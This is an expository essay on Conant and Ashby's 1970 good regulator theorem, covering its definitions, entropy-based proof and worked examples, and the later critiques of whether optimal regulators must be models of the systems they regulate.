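# The good regulator theorem, and whether finite agents can carry out the policies it calls for

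## What did Conant and Ashby mean by a regulator and a model?

The good regulator theorem is a result in cybernetics, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener named in 1948 and described as the study of control and communication in animals and machines. A regulator keeps some outcome steady despite disturbances, as a thermostat does for the temperature of a room and a nervous system does for the temperature of the blood. Roger Conant, an information engineer at the University of Illinois, and W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and one of the main theorists of cybernetics, published the theorem in 1970. They claimed that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. The physicist James Crutchfield has since written a commentary on their paper, and his *Requisite Complexity* treats the present-day study of complex systems as a revival and extension of Wiener's programme.

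By 1970 people were modelling many kinds of systems in order to control them. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) mentions the air traffic around New York, the hormone balance of the pregnant sheep and the flow of money between banking centres. But nobody had shown that a controller needs a model. The person building a model, or the sponsor paying for it, could decide at any moment that another method was better and that the model had been a waste of time. Work that Conant published in 1969 had hinted at a closer connection between regulation and modelling, and he and Ashby wanted to know whether regulation requires a model.

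Conant and Ashby hoped for a fairly modest practical benefit in engineering. Someone designing a traffic controller for an airport could start by modelling the flows around it without fearing that the work would turn out useless. Their hopes for the study of the brain were much larger. Many people had suggested that the brain builds models of its surroundings, but only as a possibility, as far as Conant and Ashby knew. If successful regulation requires a model, and the brain regulates for its owner's survival, then the brain has to build models and experimenters can look for them. Conant and Ashby spoke of founding a "theoretical neurology". They compared the brain with the heart, which people two centuries earlier had assumed must pump in the right way, without knowing what that way was. Hydraulic engineers now know enough about pumping to work out what a heart ought to do and to measure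 how well it does it. A theory of regulation would let researchers do the same for the brain.

That is a lot to conclude from one short proof, and the conclusion depends heavily on what "good", "regulator" and "model" mean in it. Conant and Ashby spent more of the paper on those words than on the proof.

### The five sets

Conant and Ashby took their account of regulation from Sommerhoff's 1950 book *Analytical Biology*. The account has five parts, each a set of possible events, and they illustrated these with a hunter firing at a passing pheasant and with the running of an airport.

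| Set | What it contains | The hunter | The airport |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, disturbances | Whatever tends to drive the outcome away from what is wanted | The angle of the bird's flight, the hunter's posture, the wind, the light | Snow, varying demand, mechanical emergencies |
| S, system events | What happens in everything apart from the regulator | The movements of bird and gun | Positions of aircraft, fuel left in their tanks |
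| R, regulator events | What happens in the regulator | What happens in the hunter's brain | What happens in the control tower |
| Z, outcomes | Everything that may result, good or bad | Hits and misses | All possible events at the airport |
| G, good outcomes | The part of Z that regulation should secure | Hits | The good events |

A disturbance produces an event in S and evokes a response in R, and together these determine the outcome. Conant and Ashby wrote this as three mappings, where a mapping is a rule that assigns exactly one result to each input. The mapping φ takes each disturbance to a system event, ρ takes each disturbance to a regulator event, and ψ takes a pair of events, one from R and one from S, to an outcome in Z. The bird's angle of approach shapes its path past the gun (φ) and, through the hunter's eyes, his aim (ρ). The path and the aim together determine whether the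 shot hits (ψ).

Only ρ is open to design. The rest is what Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, called the hard external world, which a would-be regulator has to take as given. Ashby's theory also does not determine which outcomes are acceptable, such as staying dry for a cat or staying wet for a fish. Someone must specify them before the theory can be applied.

The "system", S, is everything in the set-up except the regulator. Conant and Ashby also called it the "reguland". The members of the sets can be anything, and they need not be numbers or have measurable distances between them. An event can include what happened earlier, so the scheme can describe a regulator with memory if the sets are defined suitably.

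### Policies, certain and random

In their proof, Conant and Ashby left out D and started from S. They assumed that each system event has a fixed probability. The list of all possible events with their probabilities, which add up to 1, is a probability distribution, and they wrote it as p(S). They described the regulator by a conditional distribution, p(R|S), read as "the probability of R given S". For each system event, it states how likely the regulator is to make each response. Later writers call such a conditional distribution a policy.

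In an exercise from Ashby's 1956 book, for example, a car's back wheels are skidding, and the tail is sliding either left or right. The driver can turn the steering wheel left or right. The car straightens if the driver steers the way the tail is sliding, and spins if the driver steers the other way. Here S is the direction of the slide, R is the turn of the wheel, and Z has two members, "straight" and "spin".

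A skilled driver turns left whenever the tail slides left and right whenever it slides right. This policy is deterministic because every probability in p(R|S) is either 0 or 1, so the slide determines the turn. A nervous driver who turns the correct way with probability 3/4 and the wrong way with probability 1/4 has a random policy. A deterministic policy can still be a bad one. A driver who always turns left has a deterministic policy, but spins the car whenever the tail slides right.

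Together, p(S), p(R|S) and ψ determine the probability of each outcome. If slides to the left and to the right are equally common, the nervous driver straightens the car with probability ½ × ¾ + ½ × ¾ = ¾ and spins it with probability ¼.

### Three ways to call a regulator successful

Conant and Ashby considered three criteria of success. Sommerhoff's scheme suggests the obvious one, that R regulates well if the outcome falls in G for every disturbance in D. By this standard, a hunter is a good regulator only if he hits the bird from every angle and in every wind. Engineers often prefer to measure outcomes on a numerical scale and ask for a small root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared distance from the target. Conant and Ashby chose the third criterion, that the outcomes should have low entropy.

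Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is, on average, before it occurs. For the set Z,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

where the sum runs over all the outcomes z that have a probability above zero. With logarithms to base 2 the answer comes out in bits. A driver who tosses a fair coin to decide which way to turn will straighten the car half the time, and the entropy is then

−(½ × log₂ ½ + ½ × log₂ ½) = ½ + ½ = 1 bit.

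The nervous driver's outcomes, split 3/4 to 1/4, are a little easier to predict:

−(¾ × log₂ ¾ + ¼ × log₂ ¼) ≈ 0.311 + 0.5 = 0.811 bits.

For the skilled driver the car always straightens. The only probability is 1, its logarithm is 0, and H(Z) is 0.

Conant and Ashby defined successful regulation as minimizing H(Z), the entropy of the outcomes. If no available response can hold the outcome constant, the minimum is above zero, and the best regulator is the one that leaves the least entropy. They chose entropy because it applies even to outcomes that can be sorted into kinds but not placed on a scale. Their examples included the species of fish that a trawler catches and the chain of amino acids that a ribosome produces. Where outcomes do have a scale, they argued, the entropy and root-mean-square criteria tend to agree, and both are zero when the outcome is perfectly constant. They conceded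 that a mathematician could construct cases in which the two criteria differ.

The entropy definition leaves out G, the set of good outcomes, and so doesn't mention what the regulator is for. A driver who turns the wrong way every time spins the car every time, so the entropy of the outcomes is 0 bits, the same as for a skilled driver. Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, repeats Daniel Scholten's example of a thermostat that brings a room to 350°F with near certainty, which makes it an excellent regulator by the entropy standard.

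Harwood proposes that low entropy is a necessary or desirable condition for a good regulator rather than a sufficient one. Low entropy does seem desirable, but it isn't necessary when G has more than one member. A thermostat that leaves the room at 19, 20, 21 or 22°C equally often has an outcome entropy of 2 bits, yet it never fails if all four temperatures are acceptable. H(Z) therefore measures predictability, which matches success in the everyday sense only if someone has already made sure that the predictable outcome is a wanted one.

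### Acting on the cause or on the error

In the scheme with five sets, the regulator receives information about the disturbance directly from D, but many real regulators do not. The thermostat of a laboratory water-bath, one of Ashby's examples from 1956, cannot detect that someone is about to lower a cold flask into the water. It responds only once the water has begun to cool. Conant and Ashby called this error-controlled regulation, because the regulator responds to a departure from the goal that has already begun. In cause-controlled regulation, it responds to the cause before the departure begins.

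Conant and Ashby use the cow as an example of an animal that does both. A centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat when the temperature of the blood falls. This is error control, because the centre responds only after the blood has cooled. But when an experimenter places a sensitive thermometer in the cow's brain and drives ice-cold air past the animal, the temperature there rises without first falling. The nerves of the skin detect the cold air and the body starts to make heat before the blood can cool, so the error-controlled reflex is only a reserve.

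Conant and Ashby judged error control to be primitive and inferior because Conant had shown in 1969 that it can never reduce the entropy of the outcomes to zero. As Ashby had explained in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, an error-controlled regulator gets its information through the quantity it is meant to hold constant, so the better it works, the less information it receives, and if it worked perfectly it would receive none. A regulator that observes the cause can, in principle, be perfect.

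The qualification "in principle" is needed because the regulator has to detect every relevant cause and predict its effect. A commenter under Harwood's post objected that a thermostat relying on the weather outside would also need information about how well the walls conduct heat, how strong the heater is and how many people and pets are in the room. The commenter added that its designer would need an indoor thermometer anyway to calibrate it. Conant and Ashby took cause control as their standard case from that point on, but said that much of their discussion would also apply to error control.

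### What counts as a model

Conant and Ashby found "model" harder to define than "regulation", and said so. They began with an undisputed example, a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral in which every length is about a hundredth of the original. A relief model of Switzerland may exaggerate the heights, so its vertical and horizontal scales differ. Mercator's projection enlarges countries more and more towards the poles, and a subway map keeps little except the connections between stations. Each step in this series is small, and none crosses a clear line between models and things that are not models. Working models also vary in how simply they correspond to their originals. A current of electrons through conducting sheets can reproduce the flow of groundwater under Arizona in real time, whereas a model sailing boat does not move in simple proportion to the full-sized boat.

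Two mathematical concepts might have been used to draw the line. Two systems are isomorphic if relabelling one, with one new label for each old one, turns it into the other. In an exercise in Ashby's 1956 book, one machine steps from a to b, b to c and c back to a, and another steps from p to r, r to q and q back to p. Renaming a as p, b as r and c as q turns the first machine into the second.

A homomorphism is looser, because it allows several states to share one new label, provided that the simplified machine still runs by a definite rule. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* has an example with five states:

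a → e, b → b, c → a, d → b, e → e.

Suppose an observer cannot tell a from d, or b from e. Call the first pair K, the second pair M, and c on its own L. Both members of K lead into M, L leads to K, and both members of M stay in M, so this observer sees a smaller machine that still follows a fixed rule: K → M, L → K, M → M. If another observer groups a, b and c together, a leads out of the group while b and c lead back into it, so no fixed rule gives the group's next state. A homomorphism is a relabelling h for which stepping the full machine and then relabelling gives the same result as relabelling and then stepping the simplified machine. In symbols, h(δ(s)) = δ′(h(s)) for every state s, where δ is the full machine's step and δ′ is the simplified machine's.

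Ashby had used these ideas in 1956 to explain what a model is. One thing is a model of another if some simplification of the first is isomorphic with some simplification of the second. A tin mouse, for example, can be a satisfactory model of a living mouse if one ignores the tin in one and the protein in the other. The definition is so broad that any lasting object counts as a model of any other, because merging all the states of a machine into one leaves only the fact that the machine persists, which is true of every lasting object. Ashby evidently saw this, since he asked his readers, as an exercise, to what degree the Rock of Gibraltar is a model of the brain.

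By 1970 Conant and Ashby had considered definitions of isomorphism for groups, for machines with inputs and internal states, and for "black boxes" of which one sees only the inputs and outputs. They concluded that isomorphism has about as many possible definitions as "model" does. They admitted that this made it possible to assert almost anything, including their own title, and then adjust the definitions until it came true. For the theorem, they settled on a minimal definition in which a regulator is a model of its system if there is a mapping h from S to R, so that each system event determines the regulator's response. The mapping may send several system events to the same response, and the regulator need not contain a replica of anything. For the skilled driver, the whole model is h, the rule "left for left, right for right".

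## What does the 1970 theorem prove?

The theorem is about the best regulators of a system, those that bring the outcome entropy H(Z) as low as it can go. Conant and Ashby stated it for "the simplest optimal regulator", and claimed that a mapping h from S to R connects the system events with that regulator's responses. Written out in full, it comes to this:

*Among the policies p(R|S) that minimize H(Z), at least one uses no randomness. For each system event s it has a single response, h(s), and makes that response with probability 1.*

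Other optimal policies may use randomness, but only to choose between responses that have the same outcome, so the randomness has no benefit. The proof is short and uses only one fact about entropy.

### The assumptions

Conant and Ashby took p(S) as given, so in their proof the regulator cannot change it. In the skidding car example, half the slides go left however the driver steers. If clumsy steering made left slides more common, p(S) would depend on the policy and the proof would not apply.

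Because ψ gives exactly one outcome for each pair of events, the only sources of chance are S and the regulator's own randomness. If the correct turn of the wheel sometimes fails because of gravel on the road, "sliding left on gravel" and "sliding left on tarmac" must be separate members of S, each with its own probability.

Because p(R|S) has separate probabilities for every member of S, the regulator can respond to any difference between system events, so the theorem assumes that it has complete information about S. Conant and Ashby did not state this assumption. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that they began with a regulator that has its own inputs, then wrote a proof in which it responds to S directly. Harwood (2025), in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, shows how much the assumption excludes, using a system whose state is a string of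 ten bits. A regulator that can read only the first five bits falls outside the theorem, because it cannot respond differently to two strings that differ only in the last five.

Finally, Conant and Ashby assumed that all optimal policies lead to the same outcome distribution p(Z). They knew that very different distributions can have the same entropy, but thought that allowing for this would complicate the proof without changing anything essential.

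### A system with three states

Suppose that a system has three possible events, or states, called a, b and c. The regulator has two responses, 1 and 2, and the possible outcomes are x and y. The map ψ is as follows:

| | State a (probability 1/2) | State b (probability 1/4) | State c (probability 1/4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | x | y | x |
| Response 2 | y | x | x |

A regulator that flips a fair coin in every state gets x half the time in a, half the time in b, and always in c. The probability of x is then

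p(x) = ½ × ½ + ¼ × ½ + ¼ × 1 = 5/8,

which leaves 3/8 for y, and the entropy is

H(Z) = −(5/8 × log₂ 5/8 + 3/8 × log₂ 3/8) ≈ 0.954 bits.

If the regulator always chooses response 1, it gets x in states a and c, and y in state b. The outcomes split 3/4 to 1/4, as they did for the nervous driver, and the entropy is 0.811 bits. But a regulator that chooses 1 in state a and 2 in state b gets x in both, and state c gives x whatever the response, so its outcome entropy is 0.

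There are eight functions from the three states to the two responses. The choice in c makes no difference to the outcome, so these come down to four cases, listed here with the coin-flipper for comparison:

| Response in a | Response in b | p(x) | p(y) | H(Z) in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0.811 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0.811 |
| coin | coin | 5/8 | 3/8 | 0.954 |
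| 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The theorem guarantees only that some deterministic regulator is among the best. Always choosing response 2, for example, is deterministic but does worse than the coin.

### The lemma: one outcome for each state

Most of the work in the proof goes into a lemma, an intermediate result about what optimal regulators do in a single state. According to the lemma, all the responses that an optimal regulator ever makes in a given state lead to the same outcome. In symbols, for each state s the set

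{ψ(r, s) : p(r|s) > 0}

has exactly one member.

The fact about entropy behind it is that making two probabilities more unequal, while keeping their sum the same, always lowers the entropy. Conant and Ashby used this without deriving it, but the derivation takes only a little calculus. Let outcomes z₁ and z₂ have probabilities p₁ and p₂, with p₁ at least as large as p₂, and move an amount δ from z₂ to z₁. Only two terms of the entropy change:

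H = −(p₁ + δ) log₂(p₁ + δ) − (p₂ − δ) log₂(p₂ − δ) + the other terms.

The slope of H as δ grows is

dH/dδ = log₂[(p₂ − δ) / (p₁ + δ)].

When δ is above zero, the fraction's numerator is smaller than its denominator. The logarithm is negative, so H keeps falling until the probability of z₂ reaches zero.

Now suppose, contrary to the lemma, that some optimal regulator makes two responses in state s, r₁ and r₂, which lead to different outcomes z₁ and z₂. The joint probability of s and r₁ is part of p(z₁), and the joint probability of s and r₂ is part of p(z₂). Moving a small amount from one of these joint probabilities to the other can make the likelier outcome even likelier. The total probability of s stays the same, so the result is a valid policy for the same system. But its outcome entropy is lower, which is impossible if the original regulator was optimal.

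In the three-state system, the same move improves the coin-flipper step by step. State a has probability 1/2, which the coin splits evenly between response 1 (outcome x) and response 2 (outcome y). Since x is already the likelier outcome, the regulator should move the 1/4 that goes to y over to x, which raises p(x) from 5/8 to 7/8 and lowers the entropy from 0.954 to 0.544 bits. In state b, the coin still sends 1/8 to y. Moving that as well brings p(x) to 1 and the entropy to 0. State c needs no change because both responses give x.

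Wentworth also covers the case where the two outcomes start out equally likely, as they do for the driver who tosses a coin. A shift in either direction then lowers H(Z), because whichever outcome gains probability becomes the likelier one. The lemma applies only to states with a probability above zero, since what the regulator does in a state that never occurs has no effect on H(Z).

Harwood reaches the same conclusion without having to ask which outcome is likelier. He wrote his proof for a regulator that may see only part of the system, but the argument also works for one that sees all of it. If a regulator randomizes between two responses in one state, the resulting outcome distribution is an average of the two it would get by always using one response or the other. Entropy is concave, so the entropy of an average is at least as high as the average of the entropies, and strictly higher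 if the two distributions differ. When they differ, at least one of the two responses, used consistently, would therefore leave less entropy than the mixture.

For example, suppose the regulator flips its coin only in state a and always chooses response 2 in state b. If it always chose response 1 in a, the outcome would always be x, with an entropy of 0. If it always chose response 2 in a, x and y would be equally likely, with an entropy of 1 bit. Flipping the coin gives x with probability 3/4, so the entropy is 0.811 bits, which is higher than the 0.5-bit average of the two fixed choices.

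A regulator can satisfy the lemma without being optimal. The regulator that chooses 2 in state a and 1 in state b satisfies it because each state has a single outcome, but the entropy is still 0.811 bits. Changing the response in just one state doesn't help. Switching to 1 in state a leaves the entropy at 0.811 bits, switching to 2 in state b raises it to 1 bit, and the response in state c makes no difference. The usual outcome is y, which state c can never produce, so the regulator can reach zero entropy only by changing its responses in a and b together.

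This happens because entropy depends on the whole distribution of outcomes. Harwood contrasts it with expected utility, the average value of the outcomes on some scale of preference, which a regulator can maximize one state at a time. Minimizing entropy one state at a time can fail, because an outcome that is predictable within each state can differ between states and so be very unpredictable overall. Always choosing response 2 has this result in the three-state system.

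### What "simplest" means

The lemma still allows some randomness. In state c, an optimal regulator may choose response 1 with any probability q from 0 to 1, because both responses give x. This gives infinitely many optimal policies, one for each q, all with the same outcome distribution.

Conant and Ashby removed this leftover randomness in the last step of the proof. For each state, they picked one of the responses that the optimal regulator sometimes makes, gave it probability 1, and gave the others probability 0. By the lemma, these responses all lead to the same outcome, so p(Z) doesn't change and the new policy is also optimal. Each state now has a single response, so the policy is a function h from S to R, which completes the proof.

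Conant and Ashby called the result the simplest optimal policy "in an obvious sense", namely that it is a mapping. They called optimal regulators that are not mappings "unnecessarily complex", which Harwood takes to mean unnecessarily random. This narrow sense of simplicity does not depend on how many parts the regulator has, how long a description of its policy would be, or how many different responses it makes, so a table with a million unrelated entries is as simple as a rule that fits on one line.

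Nor does the simplest regulator have to discard as much information as it could. In the three-state system two functions are optimal, and they differ only in state c:

- With c → 1, the regulator makes response 1 three-quarters of the time. Someone who watched only its responses would learn 0.811 bits about the state, on average.
- With c → 2, it makes each response half the time, and the same observer would learn 1 bit.

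Both are free of randomness, so both count as simplest, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

Conant and Ashby concluded from this step that anyone looking for the best regulator need only search among the functions from S to R, since no random policy can do better than the best of them. With n states and m responses there are mⁿ such functions, which is eight in the example and more than a million for twenty states and two responses.

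### Several best outcome distributions

The skidding car example violates the assumption that all optimal policies share one outcome distribution. The skilled driver and the driver who always turns the wrong way are both optimal by the entropy criterion, but they produce opposite outcomes.

The theorem still holds for the car, since each of these drivers follows a function. Harwood considers the assumption unnecessary, and the proof supports him, because it never compares two optimal policies with each other. The lemma compares an optimal policy only with an altered version of itself, and the last step doesn't change p(Z).

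The assumption that all optimal policies have the same p(Z) means that a regulator can switch at random between any two of them and remain optimal, because mixing two identical distributions gives the same distribution. Without it, switching can increase the entropy. In the car example, a driver who follows the skilled policy half the time and the wrong-way policy the other half straightens the car half the time, so the outcome has an entropy of 1 bit. The proof doesn't need this property, though, because it never mixes policies.

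### When no response can hold the outcome constant

The lowest possible entropy is zero in the examples so far, but that is a special case. In a different system, state a always leads to x and state b always leads to y, whatever the regulator does. The regulator can affect the outcome only in state c, where response 1 gives x and response 2 gives y. The probabilities of a, b and c are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

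If the regulator chooses 1 in state c, x has probability 0.7 and the entropy is 0.881 bits. If it chooses 2, each outcome has probability 0.5 and the entropy is 1 bit. So the best choice is 1, and no regulator can remove the remaining 0.881 bits. The lemma still holds because each state leads to one definite outcome, and all the remaining uncertainty comes from not knowing which state will occur.

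If we exchange the probabilities of a and b, so that b is the common state, the best response in c changes from 1 to 2, even though the probability of c and the outcomes of its two responses stay the same. The function h therefore depends on p(S) as a whole. Conant and Ashby recognized that h has to change as p(S) changes. They argued that if the statistics of the system drift slowly, the theorem applies to any period over which p(S) is nearly constant, and that a system that varies in time needs a model that varies with it. The zero-entropy regulator of the earlier three-state system doesn't need to adjust when p(S) changes, because its outcome is x in every state.

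### The function may merge states

In their abstract, Conant and Ashby claimed that a regulator which is as successful and as simple as possible "must be isomorphic with the system being regulated". If "isomorphic" means related by a one-to-one relabelling, their proof establishes less. In the three-state system, the function with c → 1 gives a and c the same response, and the function with c → 2 gives b and c the same response. The regulator has only two responses, so no function could give each of the three states a different one, yet the regulator is perfect. The function h is one-to-one only when every state gets its own response, as in the case of the skilled driver.

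Conant and Ashby did say in the body of the paper which of the many kinds of isomorphism they had in mind. It applies when a common input, such as a disturbance d, acts on both the system and the regulator. In the notation of their five sets, where φ takes the disturbance to a system event and ρ takes it to a response, the condition is

ρ(d) = h(φ(d)) for every disturbance d.

They regarded this as a stronger kind of modelling than a bare function from S to R, because the regulator and the system start from the same input and end in events that h connects. But this h can merge states too. The equation also requires the regulator to respond in the same way to any two disturbances that lead to the same system event. For example, the driver steers left whether ice or hard braking has set the tail of the car sliding to the left.

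## Does the proof support the paper's title?

Most people would expect much more than a function that may merge states from a paper whose title promises a model in every good regulator. Some readers have struggled even to work out what the theorem is. In "The Internal Model Principle", a 2016 post on his blog Azimuth, the mathematical physicist John Baez wrote that he got stuck when he tried to read the paper. He complained that Conant and Ashby used basic notation in unusual ways and did not state their hypotheses and conclusion clearly, so he offered his own guess at the theorem's core. Wentworth, in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, thought the title and summary might be the most misleading he had ever seen on a mathematics paper. Given the proof's assumptions, its lemma and last step are correct. The problems are with the words "every", "good" and "model", and with what the regulator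 gets to see.

### "Every"

In their comments on the proof, Conant and Ashby conceded that some optimal regulators are not models, so the "every" in their title does not hold. They called these regulators unnecessarily complex. One example is a regulator that tosses a coin in state c of the three-state system.

This concession weakens their case less than it seems to. By the lemma, the state determines the outcome under every optimal regulator, including the random ones. Every optimal regulator must also respond differently to some states. Only response 1 gives x in state a and only response 2 gives x in state b, so any regulator that reaches zero entropy must respond differently to a and b, whatever it does in c.

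It is less clear that the random regulators are more complex. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, takes "simplest" to mean having the lowest H(R|S), the uncertainty that remains about the response once the state is known. He points out that a regulator that follows the system without noise might be harder to build than one with some noise.

The title also uses the word "good", but the theorem covers only optimal regulators. A driver who steers the right way 99 times in 100 is good by ordinary standards and leaves an outcome entropy of only 0.08 bits. But the theorem does not apply to this driver, whose response is not a function of the slide.

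### Constants and copies

Thobani uses an example from golf to show how little the 1970 definition of a model requires. A putter can meet the ball at any angle between 60 and 120 degrees, and the ground slopes so that the ball always ends up in the hole. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is then an optimal regulator with no randomness. Because a constant is a function of anything, the putter's angle is a function of the hole's location, and the putter counts as a model of where the hole is.

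Wentworth's example at the other extreme is a regulator that returns the state unchanged. This identity function counts as a model of the system, however complicated the system is. A mechanical linkage that copied the direction of a skid to the front wheels would do exactly what the skilled driver does.

The best defence of the definition is that the function h keeps as many distinctions as the task requires. On the golfer's slope the task requires none, so we should expect h to be constant. That is a sensible account of what regulation needs, but it abandons the title's claim that every good regulator must be a model, because the fixed putter regulates perfectly and carries no information about anything. The identity function is easier to defend. If a model is something that corresponds to its original, as the replica of Chartres cathedral does, then a perfect copy is an excellent model.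 Calling it one seems silly only to someone who expects the regulator to have inferred the state from other evidence, whereas the proof gives the regulator the state directly.

### A regulator that already has the answer

The proof lets the regulator respond to S directly. The resulting problem is not equivalent to the one Conant and Ashby started from, and Wentworth complains that they never mentioned this.

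Conant and Ashby concluded that their proof applies equally well whether the regulator gets its information directly from the disturbance or through the system, because the proof does not mention the regulator's inputs. This is partly right, since p(R|S) can describe how often each response accompanies each state, whatever the regulator senses. But the lemma depends on changing the responses in one state without changing them in the others, and a regulator can do that only if it can tell that state apart from the others.

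Suppose a driver senses the direction of a skid correctly nine times out of ten. If he steers by what he senses, he straightens the car with probability 0.9, and the outcome has an entropy of 0.469 bits. No regulator with the same senses can achieve a lower entropy. Yet when the tail slides left, he usually turns left and straightens the car, but sometimes turns right and spins it, so neither the lemma nor the theorem is true of him.

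Wentworth's first repair gives the regulator inputs from which it can work out the state exactly. He believes this is what Conant and Ashby intended.

### What happens inside the regulator

Even a regulator that has to work out the state from other evidence need not do so in any recognizable way. One hunter might estimate the pheasant's speed and direction, predict its path and aim ahead of it. Another, after thousands of shots, might aim correctly by habit whenever a bird appears. If they always aim alike, p(R|S) is the same for both, so no theorem about p(R|S) can distinguish them. Wentworth describes the optimal regulator without unnecessary noise as equivalent to one that first reconstructs the system's state and then acts on it, but this equivalence doesn't show that the regulator reconstructs anything.

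Conant and Ashby could reply that they never required a reconstruction. Their title says that the regulator must *be* a model, not that it must contain one, and they allowed in their discussion that a model might develop as the regulator improved, without anyone building it explicitly. On this reading, the match between the second hunter's aims and the birds' flights is itself the model. This reading is consistent with the proof, but it doesn't support the stronger claims for which some people cite the theorem. Thobani lists several such citations. Seligman and three co-authors wrote in 2013 that the brain must build and use a model of its environment to regulate its interactions with that environment, and by a model they meant something that can simulate possible futures. A 2020 advice paper for new robotics graduate students cites the theorem as showing that learning an optimal policy entails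 learning a model.

Control theory has a stricter definition, in a family of results called the Internal Model Principle. The version that Thobani examines, published by W. Wonham in 2018, requires a one-to-one match between the states of the controller and the states of the outside source of disturbances. A fixed rule must also determine the controller's next state from its present one. A putter stuck at 63 degrees fails this test if the hole moves.

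Thobani argues that the stricter definition is still too weak, using a bicycle's suspension as his example. The controller is a spring, and the disturbances come from the ground under the front wheel. Higher ground pushes harder on the spring, so each height has its own spring length. Thobani supposes that the ground levels out by a simple rule, with each change in height half the one before until the changes are so small that they stop. The spring's states then follow a rule too, and the spring meets both requirements. But it doesn't predict the terrain, and if someone lifted the bicycle off the ground, the spring would no longer carry any information about the heights to come.

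One could demand that the controller keep matching its surroundings after they stop affecting it. Thobani answers with the example of a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. The first wave either flings the rock up the beach or drags it down to the seabed, and it stays there. If the rock also contains a clock, such as a regular pattern of radiation, its position and the clock together determine the height of every later wave. One can therefore divide the rock's states into a group that corresponds to high waves and a group that corresponds to low ones. Thobani adds that nobody could use the rock for prediction, because the list of states in each group would be infinitely long. That seems wrong when the waves simply alternate, since anyone who could read the clock as a count of waves would only need to check whether the count was odd or even. His other objection, that the rock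 itself does nothing with the match, is more convincing.

He proposes that a real model must make predictions that a controller or person can use to guide their actions. Conant and Ashby's proof doesn't show that a good regulator needs such a model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, instead treat the model as something an observer attributes to the regulator.

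### A street full of garbage

A commenter on Wentworth's post considered it a serious flaw that H(Z) leaves out G, the set of good outcomes, and gave the example of a street that tends to fill with garbage. A regulator can try to keep the street clean, but it sometimes fails because of chance influences. If it does nothing, the street is reliably full of garbage.

Suppose that cleaning works on 70% of days. A regulator that always cleans leaves an outcome entropy of 0.881 bits, and one that never cleans leaves none. The regulator that never cleans is therefore optimal, and it also counts as a model of the street because its response is constant. Doing nothing would still give the lowest possible entropy even if the regulator could see in advance which days cleaning would fail.

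Another commenter replied that a "good" regulator here is one that keeps the outcome regular, and that Conant and Ashby stated this definition openly. They did, but then the title is about regularity, not success. Thobani reports a more interesting defence from a reviewer of his paper, who suggested that Conant and Ashby may have thought the hard part was keeping the outcome within a narrow range, and that where the range lies was a matter of choice. This is roughly right for a thermostat with a dial, but not for the street, where one of the two predictable outcomes takes no effort and the other is impossible to achieve.

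Wentworth replied to the commenter that entropy is an acceptable criterion because one can choose which variable's entropy to minimize. He proposed attaching coin tosses to the outcomes, with more tosses for worse ones, and counting their results as part of the outcome. If a dirty street brings k tosses of a fair coin and a clean street brings none, the outcome has k bits of entropy under the idle regulator and 0.881 + 0.3k bits under the one that cleans. With three tosses, cleaning gives the lower entropy, 1.781 bits compared with 3.

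With only one toss, however, doing nothing still scores better, at 1 bit against 1.181, because the uncertainty about whether the street will be clean also counts. Another commenter worked out a correction that cancels this extra term, but it makes the amount of added randomness depend on how probable each outcome is, and so on the regulator's policy. Wentworth also conceded that the 1970 proof does not work for his construction. In that proof the state and the response determine the outcome, but here it also depends on the coin tosses. Whoever assigns the tosses also has to know which outcomes are bad, so the construction still needs the set G.

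### Thermostats and other working controllers

Richard Kennaway, commenting under *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, objected that the theorem leaves out ordinary control systems. A room thermostat, for example, is error-controlled, meaning that it senses the outcome Z and not the disturbance. He concluded that the theorem doesn't cover any control system that senses the variable it controls.

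Harwood answered that his diagram covers a single time step, and that several joined end to end would form a feedback loop. For a thermostat, the current temperature would be the system event, and the temperature a moment later would be the outcome. This works for one step, though the resulting "model" is just the rule that turns the heating on below a certain temperature and off above it. Over many steps, it violates the assumption that the regulator cannot change p(S), because heating the room now changes the temperatures that the thermostat will meet later.

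Kennaway also rejected the division into steps, because time is continuous for a thermostat. He said that engineers who need precise temperature control use a PID controller, which acts on the present error, the accumulated past error and the rate at which the error is changing. He had looked at the manual of one commercial device and found that it senses only the temperature it controls, with no sign of a model. Another commenter pointed out that PID controllers often perform well but are not optimal in general, and that the theorem is about optimal regulators. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but it also means that a controller can work very well without the kind of model Kennaway was looking for.

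The dispute resumed under Harwood's 2025 post, where a commenter asked for one practical example of a system that fits the theorem. Harwood did not think he could find one that met all the commenter's objections. He called the set-up a toy model and said he was sure the theorem was useless for most practical applications of control theory. He was interested in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are and how they pursue goals. He thought entropy reduction was worth understanding separately because it is often part of reaching a goal. The commenter replied that using whatever means are available to reach a goal is practically the definition of a control system, so a theory of agents that does not cover thermostats has missed something. Harwood's defence justifies studying the theorem, but it does not justify the reassurance that Conant and Ashby offered the airport engineer.

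### The corollary about the brain

Two claims still hold. First, if a regulator can respond separately to each system event, at least one of its best policies is deterministic. Second, in cause-controlled regulation, where the disturbance determines the system event, a regulator that senses the disturbance can follow such a policy. Its responses then vary with the system's events as far as the outcome requires.

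Conant and Ashby drew a much bolder conclusion about the brain, that it must form models as it learns and that this was no longer open to question. The proof does not cover learning, because it compares finished policies and leaves open how a regulator arrives at one. Nor has anyone shown that the brain minimizes the entropy of some outcome, and its senses do not give it the complete state of its surroundings. Even without these problems, a simple reflex would be enough to satisfy the theorem. A leg that kicks the same way whenever a doctor taps the knee is a model in the 1970 sense, because its response is a function of the tap, and nobody had doubted that brains contain models of that kind.

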